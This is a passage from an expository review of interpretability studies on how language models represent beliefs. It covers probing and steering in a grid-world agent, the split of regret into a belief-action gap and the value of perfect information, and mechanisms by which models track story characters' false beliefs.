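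A researcher could tell a belief from a habit of picking expensive flights by asking a different question about the same traveller. In the small example, after the edit towards expensive flights, the researcher could ask which flight the traveller would like least. A model that uses the edited state as a belief should answer Flight 1, while one that habitually picks expensive flights would still answer Flight 3. The researcher could also ask the model to rate the traveller's preference for price from 1 to 5, as Qiu and colleagues did without any edit. When they put Bayes-trained Gemma's ratings into the program's calculation, the results matched the traveller's choice 72 per cent of the time, almost as often as Gemma's own recommendations. For Bayes-trained Qwen, the figures were 36 per cent using its ratings and 68 per cent for its direct recommendations. Gemma's ratings and recommendations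 may therefore draw on the same representation, in which case one edit should change both, but Qwen's probably draw on different ones.

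## Grid-world agents: measuring beliefs, values and actions together

The flight task had a fixed goal, so Tsvilodub and colleagues only had to estimate the model's beliefs. In a task of many steps, an agent's values may not exactly match the goal in its prompt. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore decoded an agent's beliefs from its activations, inferred its values from its choices, and calculated how well its actions fitted those beliefs and values together.

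### The grid and the agent

The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It moves around a 9-by-9 grid of text characters containing walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. The door blocks the route to the goal, so the agent has to fetch the key first. At each step the model sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves. It then reasons and chooses left, right, up or down.

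A state consists of the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. The grid has 39 squares the agent can stand on and allows 142 states. Okcu and colleagues recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions in total. At each step, they also made the model choose without reasoning, for comparison.

They trained separate probes for position, key and door on the activations of three tokens, either the last three of the prompt or the last three of the reasoning. To get a belief about the whole state, they multiplied the three probabilities,

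q(x, y, h, d) ∝ q_pos(x, y) · q_key(h) · q_door(d),

and rescaled the results to add up to 1 over the 142 possible states. The table gives the probes' accuracy on states outside their training set.

| Decoded property | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

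Guessing the exact position would succeed 2.6 per cent of the time, so the probes always found something, but much less after reasoning.

The prompt gives the agent's position, so it is odd to speak of uncertain beliefs here. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had chosen fully visible grids for the same model partly so that it wouldn't need beliefs about anything hidden. A vague decoded belief may therefore reflect a weak probe more than an uncertain agent. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly about 15 states, it always correctly identified which neighbouring squares were blocked, while the probes were right between 73 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. But they had to ask in a separate run, and the questions may have drawn out information that the model hadn't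 used when it chose its move.

### Inferring values from choices

Working out an agent's objective from its actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. The version here gives each state s a value,

g(s) = θ·φ(s),

where φ(s) is the model's average activation in that state and θ is a list of fitted weights. Every move a leads to a known next state, T(s, a), and the method assumes that the agent chooses with probability

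P(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σ exp(g(T(s, a′))),

where the sum runs over the four moves. If moving up leads to a state worth 2 and the other moves lead to states worth 0, the agent should move up 71 per cent of the time. Fitting adjusts θ to make the agent's actual moves as probable as possible. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after it.

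### Splitting the regret

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to being in state A and 0.4 to being in state B. Going left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent goes right, even though going left has the higher expected value (0.6 versus 0.4).

The agent's regret is the value it loses compared with the best move for its actual state. That is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so its expected regret is 0.6. Even going left would have had an expected regret of 0.4, because the agent doesn't know where it is. Only the remaining 0.2 comes from choosing badly given its beliefs.

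Okcu and colleagues call this avoidable part the belief-action gap, R. The other part, I, is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent could expect to gain by learning its state before choosing. If Q(s, a) is the value of the state that move a leads to, and E is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs, then

R = max E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[max Q(s, a′)] − max E[Q(s, a′)],

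where each maximum is over the possible moves a′. The total expected regret is R + I. In the example, going right has an expected value of 0.4, going left has 0.6, and choosing with full knowledge has 1. The next table varies the beliefs and the move.

| Beliefs | Move | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
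| 0.6 and 0.4 | Left | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the agent moves right, its gap falls from 0.8 to 0 as its belief becomes vaguer, even though the move and the values stay the same.

### Before and after reasoning

These are the averages over all 3,194 decisions. Entropy measures how spread out the decoded belief is.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
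|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs and values without improving its beliefs about its state. For states outside the probes' training set, the gap also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, but expected regret hardly changed (0.700 and 0.670).

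A less precise belief could by itself explain the smaller gap, because it makes the expected values of the moves more alike, as in the invented example. Okcu and colleagues repeated the calculation using only decisions where every probe was right. The gap still fell, but the decoded belief also became less precise.

The fitted values also predicted the agent's moves in new states more accurately after reasoning, rising from 29.2 per cent to 45.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent. If the fitted values are wrong, sensible moves will look like mistakes, so part of the large gap before reasoning may come from errors in the values. Without reasoning, the agent heavily favoured some moves, and always predicting the most common one might have done as well as using the fitted values. The two sets of values may also be on different scales, which makes 0.467 and 0.268 hard to compare.

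One check would be to pair each move with a belief decoded from a different decision and recalculate the gap. If the gap still fell just as much after reasoning, the fall would have little to do with what the agent believed at the time.

### Preferences or mistakes?

The values are estimated from activations at the same tokens as the beliefs, so when reasoning changes those activations, it changes both estimates. Okcu and colleagues checked that the activations contain enough information to express good values. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, the method predicted 45.4 per cent of the agent's moves, but 96.0 per cent when they replaced these with the moves of a program that finds the shortest route. The activations therefore support a much better ranking of moves than the agent's behaviour displays, but this result doesn't establish what the agent values.

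A more basic difficulty is that the method infers values by assuming that the agent mostly acts on them. If an agent wants the key but turns left at a certain junction out of habit, the method will give a high value to the square on the left. The turn then matches the inferred values, so the belief-action gap is zero, even though the gap is supposed to detect failures to act on what the agent wants.

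*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine an agent's goal and how it plans to reach it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need assumptions about what counts as rational, which observation can't provide. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the question of whether a slightly wrong assumption about how an agent chooses could cause a large error in the inferred goal.

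Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values to the agent's true state, not to its decoded belief. An agent that misjudged its position, but moved sensibly given where it believed it was, would seem to have strange values. As Lewis and Davidson argued, beliefs and desires have to be inferred together, but this method infers the values by assuming that the beliefs are correct.

### Games with stated payoffs

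Researchers can avoid having to infer a model's values by writing the payoffs into the prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) does this with three models, including gpt-oss-20b. In one game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the prompt lists the points for each combination. The opponent's strategy is hidden, so the model has something to be uncertain about.

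They found that choosing the best action for the decoded beliefs would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. This is better evidence of a belief-action gap than the grid provides, because we need only assume that the model is trying to score points, which is the goal stated in the prompt. It is less certain that the decoded beliefs are the model's own. A probe trained directly on the game information in the prompt predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as one trained on activations, so the activation probe may have picked up little more than a record of past moves.

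Steering the models towards particular beliefs had only a weak effect on their actions. But, as in the flight task, sometimes the action should stay the same. In one example from Sobotka and colleagues, choosing B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, while choosing A earns 4.2 or 4.4. B is better whatever the model believes about the opponent, so editing that belief should not change its choice.

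### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the grid agent partway through its reasoning and made it choose a move, which showed how its preference developed. It typically settled on its final choice about halfway through its reasoning. Changes of preference seldom came with a change in what the model could report about the grid. In only 14 of 682 preference changes did any of six answers about the agent's state and the walls around it switch between right and wrong.

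They then gave the model the prompt from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt. Adding a single sentence that named the model's second choice as correct could also change its preferred move. It did so every time when the probability of the model's eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases.

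The agent's move therefore depends heavily on the text it has written, but replacing that text, like any change to a prompt, can't show which internal state is responsible. To look for that state, Okcu and colleagues edited the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced choice. They could predict how decisive the model was from the activations of these tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 when they used the length of the reasoning.

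| Edit to the last 12 tokens | Changed the move as intended |
|---|---|
| Steering along a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Steering along a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Patching a few dimensions from a run that favoured the intended move | 0% |
| Patching the whole activations from that run, at the best layer | 20.8% |

The steering worked no better than its random control. However, the property they decoded so well was decisiveness, which is how strongly the model favours some move, whichever move that is. None of the edits targeted the decoded position, key or door, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent uses the beliefs that were used to measure the belief-action gap.

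### What a failed intervention can show

Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model ignores the representation, because they tried only certain layers, directions and groups of dimensions. They also had no positive control, a steering direction already known to work in this model. Without one, a failure may mean either that the model doesn't use the representation or that the edit was flawed.

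Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model does and doesn't use a representation. If it does, our edit has a 30 per cent chance of working, because we may have the wrong layer or strength. If it doesn't, the edit still has a 4 per cent chance of seeming to work. After a failure, the probability that the model uses the representation is

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.96) = 0.42,

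hardly lower than before. If a positive control had convinced us that an edit of this kind works 90 per cent of the time on a representation in use, the same failure would lower the probability to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.96), or 0.09.

The whole-activation patch is a partial control. It replaced the full activations at those 12 tokens in one layer but redirected only about a fifth of the choices, so a narrower edit there was unlikely to redirect many. The model could still use the rest of its reasoning, which had a median length of 1,480 tokens when complete.

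Arghal and colleagues moved either the agent or the goal in a small grid so that the best move changed, checked that gpt-oss-20b chose correctly both times, and patched activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens that describe the grid. This null result would be misleading on its own, because the model must have been using the positions to change its choice when the agent or the goal moved. Patching every layer at once did change the move, but at the tokens describing the grid this is almost the same as changing the prompt, so we learn little from it about where the model keeps the information.

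A null result may also occur because later layers compensate for the intervention. When McGrath and colleagues ablated a middle layer, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

A positive control helps to interpret a null result only if the control works. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether Gemma 3 4B gambles differently after final gains and losses than after ones that are still open. They could decode whether the outcomes were final or open, but steering along that direction left the median bet unchanged at all five strengths. As a control, they steered along a similar direction and asked the model whether the outcomes it was reading about were final or open. The share it labelled as final rose only from 14 to 20 per cent, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. An edit that barely changes the model's label can't be expected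 to change its bet, which depends less directly on the same information.

### Amplifying the belief a model did not choose

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tested a proposed indicator of consciousness in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, first posted in February 2026, and got a positive result. The indicator requires, among other things, that an agent's beliefs guide its actions. One prompt says that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked. The model had learned in training that the answer is Paris, so the two cities compete as it reasons.

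They define a belief as a representation of a concept that arises in response to the input and shapes what the model does. To measure one, they take an activation from the model's reasoning, insert it into an unrelated prompt for a description of something, and check whether the model's description mentions Paris or London. They repeat this across many tokens and layers. The difference between the two cities' scores predicted the model's final answer in 90 per cent of cases, while counting how often each candidate appeared in the reasoning predicted it in 73 per cent.

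For the intervention, they took an activation h′ that encoded the answer the model had not chosen, and added it to the activation h at every tenth token of the reasoning:

h̃ = (h + αh′) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αh′‖.

The fraction restores the original length of h, so the edit changes only its direction. The balance between the two answers moved as expected in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance, depending on the model, the task and the answer they amplified. The controls, which they ran on Llama 3.3 70B with factual questions, make this result more convincing.

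| Added activation | Balance moved as expected | Final answer switched |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes the unchosen answer | 79% | 28% |
| Comes from an unrelated position | 42% | 6.5% |
| Random noise | 53% | 4.6% |

The test of final answers used a slightly stronger edit. The answers still switched 19 per cent of the time when the model had to reproduce its original reasoning word for word, so changes in the reasoning text were not the only cause.

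Part of the contrast with the grid comes from how the studies measure success. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count a small shift in the balance, whereas Okcu and colleagues count only a changed move in the grid. Measured by changed answers, the success rates are 28 and 3.6 per cent respectively. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also repeated their edit throughout reasoning that averaged about 100 tokens for Llama, while Okcu and colleagues edited one short window in text that was often far longer. The studies also used different models, and recalling a city is simpler than planning a route.

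The definition of belief may matter most. An activation that made the model write "not Paris" would still count as a Paris belief, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that they don't measure what the model holds to be true. Strengthening the concept of London could make the model more likely to answer "London" without changing what it represents about where Auriol worked. The unrelated activation doesn't rule this out, because it promotes neither city. Asking which of the two cities Auriol did *not* work in would test this. If adding the London activation changes a belief about Auriol, the model should answer "Paris". If it only strengthens the concept of London, the model should answer "London" again.

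## Stories about what other people believe

A researcher who edits a model's representation of where George Auriol worked has to guess what else the edit will affect. The effects are easier to predict in stories, because the plot determines what each character believes. Psychologists devised a well-known example in the 1980s to test young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally didn't see the move, so she will look in the basket. Psychologists call this a false-belief story, and they use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others think and want.

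To answer correctly, a model has to distinguish what Sally believes from what is true in the story. The model doesn't believe either one in the ordinary sense, because the story is fictional. But if an edit changes the model's representation of whether Sally saw the move, the answer should change from "basket" to "box". This prediction assumes that the model is trying to answer the question.

### Decoding what a character believes

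In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained linear probes on the attention heads of a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, the probes could separately decode what the protagonist believes and what an all-knowing reader would believe.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 12 Llama 2 and Pythia models. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, "the pitcher contains almond milk" is true in the story but false from Noor's point of view. Probes for the facts of the story were almost perfect, and reached 95 per cent accuracy even in a model with 70 million parameters. Probes for Noor's view reached only about 80 per cent in Llama 2 13B and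 60 per cent in Pythia 12B.

The probes for Noor's view were also sensitive to changes in the prompt. Their accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant statement from another story. It fell even when the prompt specified that the statement was about the end of the story, which should have helped. The same changes hardly affected the probes for the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence requires that a representation of belief not depend on irrelevant text.

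Bortoletto and colleagues then tried to correct the models' mistakes by steering along v, the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers to the same stories. The table gives the percentage of stories the model got right both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it.

| Question | Llama 2 13B chat, before | After | Llama 2 70B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
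| What does Noor believe, given what Noor saw? | 47% | 91% | 78% | 95% |
| What will Noor do? | 38% | 54% | 48% | 73% |
| What does Noor believe, given what Noor did? | 31% | 87% | 32% | 83% |

They learned v only from questions of the first kind, so its effect on the other two is impressive. But v may represent something like "this answer fits the story" rather than Noor's point of view. A control task replaced the coworker's swap with an event that didn't affect the milk, such as a musician starting to play. Nobody in these stories has an outdated belief, but steering still raised the 13B chat model's accuracy from 84 to 97 per cent. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does no harm. It also suggests that steering helps with more than false beliefs.

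### A proposed mechanism, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested a complete account of how a model reaches its answer. In their basic story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. They asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds. They also told it that characters know only about actions they performed or saw, and that the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief. Llama 3 70B answered 95 per cent of these questions correctly, and 92 per cent when the story also specified who could see whom.

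The proposed causal model begins by numbering the characters, containers and drinks separately, in order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each number 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each number 2. The model then uses what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which copies a piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside content that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, goes to the place where the model will use that content. When the pointer matches the address, attention fetches the content.

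Here is how the account works for the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

1. At the word "beer", the model stores the address (character 1, container 1) beside the content "drink 1". At "coffee", it stores (character 2, container 2) beside "drink 2".
2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model creates the pointer (character 2, container 2) at the last token.
3. This pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention fetches "drink 2". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
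4. "Drink 2" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches a copy of "drink 2" at the word "coffee", and attention fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is (character 1, container 2). It matches neither address, so the answer should be "unknown".

Attention can do this matching because the weight it gives an earlier token is proportional to

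exp(q·k / √d), where q = W_Q h_last and k = W_K h_earlier.

Here h_last and h_earlier are the activations at the last token and the earlier one, W_Q and W_K are matrices fixed by training, and d is the number of entries in q and in k. If the pointer makes q line up with the k that comes from the address, most of the attention goes to the earlier token. Storing addresses is useful because the model processes the story before it has any information about the question.

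### Testing each step

Step 4 of the account can be tested with a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is still about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "tea", which is drink 1. The last token's activation from this story is then patched into the run on the original story. If the activation already holds the word, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it holds only the pointer "drink 1", as the account implies, the model should look up drink 1 in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

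Prakash and colleagues found both results in different layers of the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. Patches in layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tested. The model therefore seems to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56. The next table adds the tests of the earlier steps, all with "coffee" as the original answer.

| Patched activations | Source story | Layers | Answer |
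|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Order reversed, new drinks | 34–52 | "beer" |
| Last token | Order reversed, new drinks | After 56 | "tea" |
| Both drinks | Order reversed, same drinks | 33–38 | "beer" |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' activations frozen | Order reversed, new drinks | 20–34 | "beer" |

In the third test, each drink keeps its own word but receives the other drink's numbers, so the pointer for Carla and the cup leads to "beer". In the last test, Carla and the cup become number 1 while the drinks' activations are frozen, which keeps the addresses unchanged, so the pointer again leads to "beer". Without freezing, the addresses change along with the pointer. The two should then still match at "coffee", and the patch did not produce "beer". A researcher who ran only the unfrozen version might have concluded that the numbers don't matter.

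A similar false negative could have occurred with visibility. If the story says that Bob can see Carla's actions, he should know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which that character could not. Patching the sentence about visibility changed "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. This is expected if the model uses a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves them mismatched.

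The results were similar in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. In stories with three characters, however, none of the three models could reliably handle information about who saw whom. The basic stories also include no false beliefs, because each container is filled only once and a character either has a true belief about it or has none. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same mechanism in stories that do include false beliefs, such as those about Noor, but different parts of the activation held the pointers in those stories.

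### One store for belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts in which belief and reality conflict. For example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. A model could store "blue" with a label marking it as Anna's belief, or it could store both colours in the same way and select one when it reaches the question.

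The researchers trained a small subspace (a set of directions) so that swapping its contents between runs changed the model's answer about Anna's belief. They then tried to change the answer about the real colour using the same subspace. A score of 1 means the subspace controlled the second answer as fully as the first.

| Model | Belief subspace used on questions about reality |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.95 |
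| Mistral 7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.89 |

Random subspaces scored about 0.03. The store that controls the answer therefore seems to be shared. Yet in one Qwen model, a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the clause about belief from those in the clause about reality. This distinction was encoded outside the part of the activation that the swap test had found.

Steele and colleagues describe the swap as taking place at the answer token. A subspace there might hold only the word the model is about to write, which would naturally be the same for both questions. But they got similar results in a 7B model as early as a quarter of the way through its layers, where a subspace is less likely to hold only that word.

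The choice between the colours depends on a different subspace, at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router. Suppose the prompt ends with "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the real colour, red. Steele and colleagues patched in the router from a prompt about someone's belief concerning another object, say a green hat. The model would answer "green" if the patch carried over the colour, and "blue" if it carried over only the instruction to use the belief. It answered with the cup's believed colour every time. A separate router switched the answer from the believed colour to the real one, and using either router in place of the other recovered at most 16 per cent of the effect in the main tests.

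Ablation adds evidence that the models normally use these routers. In OLMo 2, deleting the belief router reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 96 per cent to zero, and deleting the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. In Qwen, however, patching in a belief router when the question was already about belief sometimes disrupted the answer, although it should have changed nothing.

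### Outdated photographs and Python variables

A mechanism that chooses between an old value and a current one need not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three tasks. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third uses Python code in which a list, a, changes after it is assigned to b. If the code says "b = a.copy()", b keeps the old contents, but if it says "b = a", b changes too.

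In Qwen2.5 14B, mostly the same attention heads affected the choice between old and current values in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 between their effects. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of these heads while the model answered questions about Alice's belief. Directions learned from belief stories changed the difference between the two possible answers' scores by 20.9 more than random directions of the same size did. The figure was 23.2 for directions learned from photographs and 15.6 for those learned from code. These effects are all very large, since an increase of 1 in the difference multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2.7. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads changed the difference by less than 1.

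Transfer was weaker in other cases. On the code task, directions from beliefs and photographs had less than 40 per cent of the effect of directions from code. The model may therefore have separate components for each task as well as shared ones. But a photograph has no beliefs, so a successful edit to the shared components is not evidence that the model has a special representation of other minds.

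### The model's answer and someone else's

The stories about the cup and the food truck are fictional, so they reveal little about what a model itself holds to be true. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used real facts instead, in experiments that an AI system designed and ran. For example, a prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model then has to say either where the final really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is.

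In Pythia 1B, ablating one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about the other person's belief from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on questions about the facts remained at 71 per cent. Ablating a different group of heads reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 78 to 21 per cent. Ablating random heads made little difference. The model can therefore lose most of its ability to report someone else's belief while still answering questions about the facts, and vice versa.

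When Wang and colleagues ablated the second group of heads, accuracy about James's belief rose to 100 per cent, apparently because the model had started giving his answer to both questions. These heads may normally stop the model from copying a claim in the prompt, rather than contain its beliefs. The knowledge that the final is in New Jersey could be somewhere else.

### What carries over to a model's own beliefs

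Researchers could use Prakash and colleagues' method to study a model's own beliefs. They would need to propose where the model marks a claim as true, which later step reads that mark, and how that step combines it with the goal in the prompt. Each part of this account would yield a separate prediction. The most useful predictions would be answers like "beer" in the story about Carla, which neither run would have given and which damage to the model is unlikely to produce. Such an account is harder to write without a story that determines the right answer.

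Tracking characters' beliefs doesn't show that a model has beliefs of its own. To explain what an ancient astronomer thought, a model has to represent "the sun orbits the Earth" as the astronomer's view, but it can do this whether it represents the claim as false or has no view of its own. Nor does tracking the facts of a story show that the model believes them. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the all-knowing reader's view as the model's own, but "the pitcher contains almond milk" is true only within the story about Noor. A truth direction that captured the model's own beliefs would have to work on claims about the actual world, with no character or narrator to supply the answer.

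It can also be hard to tell a model's own view from a character's in conversation. After the role-play about chakras, for example, Gemma may have been answering as its character would. One could test this by learning a router from stories about Anna and ablating it during the role-play. If Gemma went back to its original answers about chakras, that would suggest it had been using the same mechanism for its character's views as for Anna's.
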